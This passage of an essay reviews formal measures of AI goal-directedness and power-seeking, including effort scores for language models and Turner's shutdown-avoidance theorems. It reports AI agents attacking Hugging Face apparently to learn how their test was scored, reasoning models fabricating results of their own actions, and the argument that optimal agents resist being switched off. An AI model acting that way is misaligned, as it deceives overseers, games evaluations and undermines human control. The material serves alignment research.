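|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | +0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 | +0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 | −0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues point out in a footnote that the score could be made negative whenever the system does worse than chance. The last column does this, and it distinguishes the two mice as long as the investigator knows to test for cheese.

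Often she won't know which utility function to use, so MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to a class of utility functions and take the highest score that any of them gives. If utility can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions: one that is higher when the mouse gets it, one that is higher when it doesn't, and one that is the same either way. For the mouse that runs away, the second function gives +0.69. Both mice therefore score 0.69 again, with or without the sign.

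Shannon's theory contains the same tie. The values 0.69 and 0.19 convert to 1 bit and about 0.28 bits, which in this example equal the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's move. A channel that flips every bit has the same capacity as a perfect one, because the receiver can flip the bits back. Someone who wants to know where the cheese is can learn as much from a mouse that always avoids it as from one that always finds it.

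The search must identify the utility function that best predicts the mouse's behavior before it produces a number, so it also determines which way the mouse runs. An investigator can keep that function along with the number, just as a reader of Carnap and Bar-Hillel can keep the set of cases a statement excludes along with the amount of information. However, the function may not be the system's real goal.

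MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where the agent has to reach a goal in one corner without being blown off a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and, at each size, scored a policy that was optimal for the reward.

| Squares that count as the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
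| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Their explanation is that when a goal is easy to reach, many policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. The scores in the middle column mostly fit this, although the last one rises slightly. The scores in the right-hand column stay high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the actual reward does. The search can miss the best function, which is why 34.3 is below 37.8. The measure therefore gives a higher score to a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimal for. The two goals produce the same behaviour while the nearest squares are open, but presumably would not if somebody blocked them.

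MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the measure can't always separate means from ends. If a system's decisions affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. For example, a mouse that wants cheese and can get it only by standing on a certain square scores at least as high for standing on the square as for getting the cheese.

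They acknowledge other limits. The score depends on the situations a system happens to meet, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the grid. It also depends on which variables the investigator thinks to test, so a low score may mean only that nobody tested the right one. Any system that doesn't act at random looks maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so they see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

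Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise further objections in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. First, we can describe the mouse's goal as this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour in the maze doesn't settle which. Second, if two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Third, if there is no cheese, every way of moving scores zero, so a mouse searching desperately scores the same as one wandering aimlessly.

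They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The race is a problem of computation. MacDermott and colleagues would accept the empty maze, since they say that the score measures evidence of goals and that a lack of evidence doesn't prove a lack of goals. The objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious, because the investigator has to choose the description. But once she has chosen, anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same number.

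### Effort on an assigned task

The mouse's score mixes up what it wants and what it can do. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may move towards the cheese only 60 per cent of the time, however hungry it is. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities. Their score is

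(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement contains a random error of about 10 per cent. If there are five blocks, two chosen at random will total 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest about 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 but actually averages 16. Its score is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or one half. A model that builds as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if its towers aren't the tallest possible.

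Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do by testing it separately on each part of the task, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in these tests. Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, 20 per cent of the model's actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it.

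The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and carried on without them. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, which is taller than any block could be.

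The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o got lower scores because they were nearly perfect at building towers when that was all they had to do, but no better than the others at the full task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouragement did not bring it close to its full ability. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the results of their own actions.

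The goal is an input here, since the researchers write it into the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how hard a model works towards that goal, not towards any goal it acquired in training, such as keeping its answers short. A score of one half could come from a model that makes little effort, or from one that is also working hard at something else. These two cases are very different for alignment, because the second model has a goal its users did not give it.

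The score also doesn't cover what happens when somebody changes the goal halfway through. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, describes a rubric that comes closer to covering this. A system gets the lowest score for purpose if it only reacts, a slightly higher one if it can restate its goal but people can easily redirect it, and a higher one still if it keeps its goal despite distractions. The levels are meant as thresholds for managing risk, so a high score isn't praise. But a developer wants a system that obeys her when she redirects it and ignores strangers who try to, and a single measure of how easily people can redirect it doesn't distinguish the two.

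### Looking inside

These measures use a system's actual or possible behaviour, so they don't show whether it represents its goal. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues thought that examining a network's internal workings might eventually reveal which variables its goals concern, with results that still hold in new situations, but they considered such methods too immature.

According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal states whether it had learned from sparse or frequent rewards, on the assumption that sparse rewards produce more goal-directed systems. As a test of goal-directedness, the classifier can be no more reliable than that assumption, and it doesn't identify the goal.

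*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports more specific evidence from language models doing multi-step coding tasks. Certain attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between positions in the text, encode the step the model is about to take. The same encoding can trigger that step in a different programming language, where the model has to write quite different text, so it seems to represent the step's aim rather than particular words. The researchers also built a probe that describes the upcoming step in ordinary language, and found its output informative even about a misaligned model's intentions.

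This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a system represents its goals, but most of it concerns small goals within assigned tasks. Reading "sort the list" from a network does not show what the network would do if nobody had asked it to sort anything. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes with behavioural tests because an agent that keeps failing may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it.

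### Where does the agent end?

Each of the definitions so far requires somebody to decide beforehand what counts as the system. For empowerment, that person has to say which variables are actions and which are observations, and for the mouse, which variable is the decision. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no definition can avoid such choices. On a common account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a frame of reference that the observer chooses.

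They illustrate the boundary between an agent and its surroundings with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person feels her way with a stick, the stick may be part of her or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. One can likewise draw the boundary of a learning program that uses a neural network around the whole network or only its last few layers, and this choice may change quantities such as the program's optimal policy.

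The source of an action depends on which causal variables are included, as Kenton and colleagues had acknowledged about their own method. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. They add that any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, which is close to Shah's point. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

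*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on a frame of reference, it is a property of the observer's perspective and so can't be an objective feature of a system. That doesn't follow. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists don't consider it subjective, because observers who choose the same frame agree on its value and can convert it to other frames. But Abel and colleagues offer no rules for converting between frames. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave the mathematical definition of a frame, and how to choose one, to later work.

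Whether a group of agents counts as one system or several can change which goal an agent has and where that goal came from. If the agents that set out to hack Hugging Face were separate systems, each one's goal came from outside, in a message from another agent, but if they were parts of one system, the goal arose within it.

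## Must a useful theory of agency drop what alignment cares about?

An investigator who uses the formal definitions of agency can often learn that a mouse's behaviour depends on where the cheese is, without learning whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it. The direction of the goal drops out, much as meaning dropped out of Shannon's theory. One could turn this comparison into an argument:

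1. Shannon's theory of information was fruitful because he left out what messages mean.
2. A formal theory of agency can be fruitful only if it leaves out something comparable.
3. In a theory of agency, this would be which goal the agent pursues.
4. People working on alignment need to know which goal an agent pursues.
5. Therefore a fruitful theory of agency will leave out something that people working on alignment need.

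Alignment does need an account of what agents are after. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had to work at OpenAI for six days to establish the agents' goal, as they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The goal seems to have been mainly to learn how their test was scored. An exact measure of how goal-directed the agents were would not have identified it. The argument's other premises are more doubtful.

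### One success is weak evidence for a rule

Leaving out meaning helped Shannon prove his theorems, but it was at most part of the reason for his success. Hartley had left out meaning twenty years earlier and got no coding theorems, because he had also left out probabilities.

Even if excluding meaning had been the whole reason Shannon's theory succeeded, one success would be weak evidence that a useful theory of agency must leave out what alignment cares about. People remember Shannon's theory because it worked, and they easily forget theories that left out just as much and led nowhere. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures of information, cont and inf, leave out what a sentence is about, and little came of them.

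A fruitful concept doesn't always leave out what its users want. Temperature leaves out how warm a thing feels, so a metal spoon can feel colder than a wooden spoon at the same temperature. But someone can still use a thermometer to find out whether her bath will scald her or her pipes will freeze.

To establish a general rule, one would have to explain why an exact concept must lose the part that people care about. Dutilh Novaes and Reck come closest to explaining this when they argue that a fruitful concept has to differ in some way from the vague one. But the difference could be an addition.

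### The case for deconfusion

Some alignment researchers expect an exact theory to help with the same question that, according to the argument, it cannot address. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, called its aim "deconfusion" in a research update signed by Nate Soares, who then led the institute (MIRI, 2018). Soares explained this roughly as being able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

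His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. By twenty, he could think about infinity clearly because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out after 1700, not because he was a better mathematician than the best of that time.

Cantor counted two collections as equally large if one can pair off their members. If eight people join the front of an infinite queue, everyone else can move back eight places, and there is still one person for each whole number, so the queue is no larger than before. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no definite answer, because removing infinitely many people from the queue might leave nobody, eight people or infinitely many. Mathematicians who adopted Cantor's theory had to give up subtracting infinities,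 but they lost only an operation that produced nonsense.

Soares also mentions Michael Faraday, who discovered much about electromagnetism and recorded it in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed Faraday's intuitions in a few lines of mathematics, which other physicists could learn and build on.

Soares thought that the concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were still confused, and admitted that he would have to be careful to avoid nonsense when explaining them. Developers can build a powerful AI system without clarifying these concepts, just as evolution, which has no concepts, produced people. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but what people want only partly matches this, so they use birth control. Likewise, developers who train a system for one goal could end up with a system that pursues another.

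One of the main things Soares wanted to make precise was the difference between the goal a system was trained for and the goal it acquires. Nothing in his examples suggests that an exact theory would have to leave this difference out. But he chose his examples from the successes, so they are no better evidence for a general rule than Shannon's theory is. He also wrote that most people at MIRI did not expect solutions to the alignment problem to compress nearly as well as calculus or Maxwell's equations.

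### A measure that fails to keep a secret

An exact definition can also fail the people who rely on it. Suppose engineers have to broadcast a signal without revealing a secret number. They might require the signal and the secret to have zero correlation. Correlation is the usual statistical measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

Suppose a signal is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the secret is its square, which is 1 or 4. Their correlation is zero because the negative signals cancel the positive ones, but anyone who receives the signal can square it to get the secret. Their mutual information is 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty about the secret.

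Squared correlation is 0 when two quantities are independent and 1 when they are identical, but many other formulas have both properties. One example is to raise 2 to the power of each quantity and take the squared correlation of the results. The two properties therefore give no reason to prefer squared correlation to other measures of how much one quantity reveals about another. There is a better reason for using mutual information, which is the average number of binary digits saved when sending one quantity to somebody who already knows the other. Only one formula gives that number.

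The same problem arises for goal-directedness. Many formulas would give a higher score to a mouse that always runs to the cheese than to one that does so 80 per cent of the time. A researcher who picks the tidiest formula has little reason to expect it to help her detect a dangerous system. Her requirements for a formula have to come from something that people need to do with the score. It isn't enough for them to single out one formula, since Floridi's requirements for informativeness did that too.

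Researchers with mathematical training are prone to a related mistake. They write down a formula early, find they can prove things about it, and then study the formula instead of the concept. One way to guard against this is to test the formula on cases where it is likely to fail, such as a goal and its opposite. The goal-directedness score that gave both mice 0.69 fails this test. For alignment, a clumsy definition that distinguished the two mice would be better than an elegant one that did not.

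Mutual information can also overstate what people can find out, because it ignores limits on computing power. A cryptographic hash function turns a number into an output from which nobody can feasibly recover it. Suppose someone picks a 60-digit number at random, writes down its hash and the hash of the next number up, and destroys the number. The two hashes look unrelated to anyone with limited computing power, but they share a great deal of mutual information, because someone with unlimited computing power could try every 60-digit number until she found the one that gave the first hash, and then calculate the second.

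So correlation can miss a link that people could use, and mutual information can include one that nobody could use. For keeping secrets, including an unusable link is the safer error, because if the mutual information is zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the secret, however powerful her computer. A secret may still be safe when the mutual information isn't zero, and most modern encryption depends on this.

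A definition is much easier to use if we know which way it errs. Alignment researchers could work with a definition of agency that sometimes gave false alarms, as long as it never missed a system with a harmful goal.

### Is agency like momentum or like fitness?

The argument assumes that a fruitful formal theory of agency is possible. People who doubt this sometimes compare momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness just as much, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Brains and neural networks are messy too, so agency may be more like fitness.

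Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, reviewed the debate about MIRI's research. They found four different claims about what it could achieve:

- Incidental utility: the research may produce some useful results, such as a better understanding of how flawed decision procedures could make an AI system fail.
- Deconfusion: it may make people less confused about agency, even if it never leads to a precise theory.
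- Precise specification: it may lead to a theory precise enough to build at least one advanced AI system that its makers understand.
- Prediction: it may lead to a theory precise enough to predict roughly what any AI system will do, however its makers built it.

The claim about prediction is by far the most ambitious, because it concerns all AI systems instead of just one. According to Rice and Manheim, no MIRI researcher seems to have made it, although AI safety researcher John Wentworth has said he is working towards a predictive theory.

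Critics have objected to each of the stronger claims. Some say research on machine learning also reduces confusion. Rohin Shah expects theories of rationality to remain too imprecise to build much on, and Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, seems to think good reasoning is inherently messy. Daniel Dewey, who was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspected that an exact theory might be "too taxing" to apply to any practical system. Developers may also build very capable systems before the theory is ready. This last objection has become stronger since 2022, because the most capable systems are still neural networks that nobody designed from a theory of agency.

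Some of this criticism does not apply to researchers with more modest aims. Rice and Manheim quote Abram Demski of MIRI, who doubts that there is "a true rationality out there in the world". He works on the foundations of agency because he is still confused about them, and he thinks safety work is fairly hopeless while people are so confused. Carnap would not have objected to this doubt, since he did not think there was a correct explicatum to find.

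Even if nobody can say in general what gives a system its goals, there could still be a useful theory of what follows from having them. Biologists have a theory like this for fitness. They can't derive an organism's fitness from its traits, but they can measure it by observation and calculate its effects. Suppose one bacterium in a thousand has a mutation that lets it leave 1 per cent more descendants in each generation than the others. If nothing else changes, half of the bacteria will have the mutation after about 700 generations, whether it helps them digest sugar or survive heat.

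### Ignoring a factor and omitting it

The calculation for the bacteria holds for every mutation with the same effect on fitness. Similarly, Shannon's theorems hold for all messages with the same probabilities. An engineer calculating how many bits she needs can ignore what the letters mean, because changing the meanings does not change the answer. In logical terms, the theorems quantify over meanings, because they begin with something like "for all messages, whatever they mean".

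Leaving out a factor that the answer depends on is different. If the right dose of a drug depends on a patient's weight, a chart that gives doses by age alone will give many patients the wrong dose. Rice and Manheim make a similar point about theories in general, that anyone who relies on an imperfect abstraction assumes it leaves out no critical factor.

Zero mutual information is a stronger guarantee of secrecy than zero correlation. Zero correlation rules out only a linear relationship between the signal and the secret, so an eavesdropper might still learn something about the secret by squaring the signal. If the mutual information is zero, the correlation stays zero whatever functions one applies to the signal and the secret, so the eavesdropper can learn nothing about the secret from the signal.

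A researcher can find out which kind of omission she has by holding fixed everything the theory includes, varying what it leaves out, and seeing whether the answer to her question changes. The result depends on the question. If she asks how much the agent with four buttons can affect what it sees, she can measure its empowerment and ignore its goal. If one of the buttons also opens a prison and she asks whether it's safe to leave the agent alone with the buttons, the goal matters a great deal.

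The argument is flawed because the claim that a theory of agency must leave out the goal has two meanings. It could mean that the theory's theorems should hold for every goal. Alignment researchers would lose nothing by that, since they could apply the theorems to any goal they liked. It could also mean that the theory can't distinguish agents with opposite goals. That would be a serious loss, but Shannon's success is no reason to think it necessary, because he succeeded with theorems of the "for every" kind.

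The existing definitions fail to distinguish opposite goals in many cases, so a useful theory of agency may still leave out what alignment researchers care about. It is also uncertain whether their questions have answers that hold for every goal. If an answer depends on the goal, a theory that ignores the goal can't provide it.

### What is true for most goals

The closest thing to a Shannon-like theorem about agents concerns power. Several writers had predicted that highly intelligent agents would tend to resist being switched off and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Others thought this prediction attributed human ambitions to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the disagreement in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by proving what optimal agents would do.

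"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" models the agent's world as a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function assigns a number to each state, rather than to whole histories, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. This restriction on goals partly answers the objection by Shah, a co-author of the paper, that any behaviour fits some utility function.

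For example, suppose a robot is at a fork. If it goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it reaches a hall, from which it can enter any one of three rooms and stay there. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so it will go to whichever of the four final states (off or one of the three rooms) has the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. In 6 of them, being off has the highest reward. In the other 18, the robot does best to go right.

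Any four different numbers would give the same result, and Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. There are infinitely many reward functions, so they take each one and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They prove that at least as many rearrangements favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the other action.

The proof relies on a symmetry in which the part of the world that the agent reaches by going right contains a copy of the part it reaches by going left. Here, each room is like the off state, since the robot can stay in either one forever. Whenever a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the off state and one of the rooms makes right the better choice. So the reward functions that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right.

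Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state as the reward per step that the agent could collect from then on, averaged over possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The hall has a power of 3/4, because the robot can choose the best of three rooms, and the largest of three such numbers averages 3/4. Going right therefore seeks power, and it is also optimal for most reward functions.

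Under these assumptions, the theorem implies that most reward functions in the video game Pac-Man make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, because death leads to one final state while staying alive leads to thousands. Turner and colleagues suggested that an optimal agent would generally stop people from deactivating it, if it could.

This result does not depend on knowing what the agent wants, just as Shannon's theorems do not depend on knowing what a message means. But it holds only for most goals, and "most" is just a count of rearrangements. The paper acknowledges that some reward functions are likelier than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. If designers reliably chose one of the 6 orders that favour being switched off, the other 18 wouldn't matter.

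Shannon's theory shows that the number of messages of some kind can be a very poor guide to how likely a source is to send one. The four-letter source almost always sends a typical message, although typical messages are a minute fraction of the possible ones.

Shannon relied on a count when he proved that nearly all codes picked at random are close to ideal. This was harmless because the engineer can choose her code at random. Nobody chooses an AI system's goal at random, so the theorem about power applies to an actual system only if its goal is typical in the right way. The goal may be typical, since people can't fully control what a system learns, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

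Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent fully observes its current state and follows an optimal policy. For the result about shutdown, they assume that it maximizes only its long-run average reward. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They expected their main conclusions to apply more widely, but admitted that learned policies are rarely optimal.

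Turner himself came to doubt the framework. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he said that maximising an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from a powerful AI system. He later accepted a critic's view that it is a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. For example, the brain that would leave the most descendants might contain an enormous amount of knowledge at birth, but knowing this doesn't help predict what people do.

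*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a later paper of Turner's, drops the assumption that policies are optimal. It shows that a range of decision-makers, including ones that learn from their environment, tend to seek power if they are retargetable, which means roughly that changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect them from one outcome to another. The result is more relevant to trained systems, but it still concerns most settings, and developers don't choose those at random either.

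### Three ways to keep what alignment needs

One response is to use a theory that ignores goals only for questions whose answers don't depend on goals. For example, a bank may require a second signature on any transfer above a certain amount. This limits how much a single clerk can steal, so the bank doesn't need to know whether she is honest. Developers could similarly use a measure of power to decide how much access to give an AI system without knowing its goals.

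Measuring power helps with risk, but only by treating every system as if it might misuse its power. It can't show which of two equally powerful systems deserves more access, which developers will eventually need to know if they want to use a powerful system. The measure is also less neutral than it looks, because in Turner's definition power depends on how likely one thinks each reward function is. If one is certain that the robot is rewarded only for being off, then the off state has the most power.

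Another response is to let the researcher specify a goal, such as avoiding shutdown, and calculate how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it pursues that goal. Shannon similarly let users of his theory specify a fidelity criterion. MacDermott and colleagues' score already works this way when the researcher specifies a utility function, and adding a sign to the score lets it distinguish the two mice.

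A criterion from outside also shows which information is worth having. Suppose someone has to guess a number chosen at random from 1 to 10 and pay the square of her error in dollars. If she knows nothing, her best guess costs $8.25 on average. Learning whether the number is odd or even gives her 1 bit and reduces the average cost only to $8. Learning whether it is above or below 5½ also gives her 1 bit, but reduces the average cost to $2. The two facts have the same mutual information with the number, but the second is worth more by her criterion. In the same way, one test might reveal which programming language an AI system favours, and another whether it will let people switch it off. Each could provide one bit about its goals, but alignment researchers would care far more about the second.

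The weakness of this approach is that someone has to think of the goal first. The farmer knows he doesn't need to distinguish rain from snow, but developers may not know which goal a system picked up in training, and a list of the goals they fear could easily omit it. They can search a large class of goals instead, but then they face the problem of opposite goals again unless they keep the best-fitting goal along with its score.

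The remaining response is to stop looking for a single explicatum. Carnap and Bar-Hillel decided that "the amount of information in a sentence" covered at least two concepts, and agency may cover more. One exact concept could measure how much a system can influence, and another how hard it works towards an assigned goal. A third could describe how it responds when people correct it. Each would need to be fruitful only for its own purpose.

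Researchers can start with one use, such as deciding whether to let a system run unsupervised, and ask what a definition of agency would have to do to be useful there. They can then do the same for other uses and compare the results. If the definitions for three or more uses agreed, that would be much better evidence of a single underlying concept than one elegant formula. Even if they disagreed, each would still be useful for its own purpose.

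The drawback of dividing agency into parts is that results about one part need not apply to another. A system that makes little effort on its assigned task may still have a lot of power, and one that accepts correction in tests may pursue an unwanted goal between corrections. Some parts may also lack a good explicatum. The hardest to define is probably the goal a system would pursue in untested situations. Whether it can be defined exactly depends partly on whether trained networks have goals stable enough to carry over to such situations, which researchers will have to find out by studying the networks.
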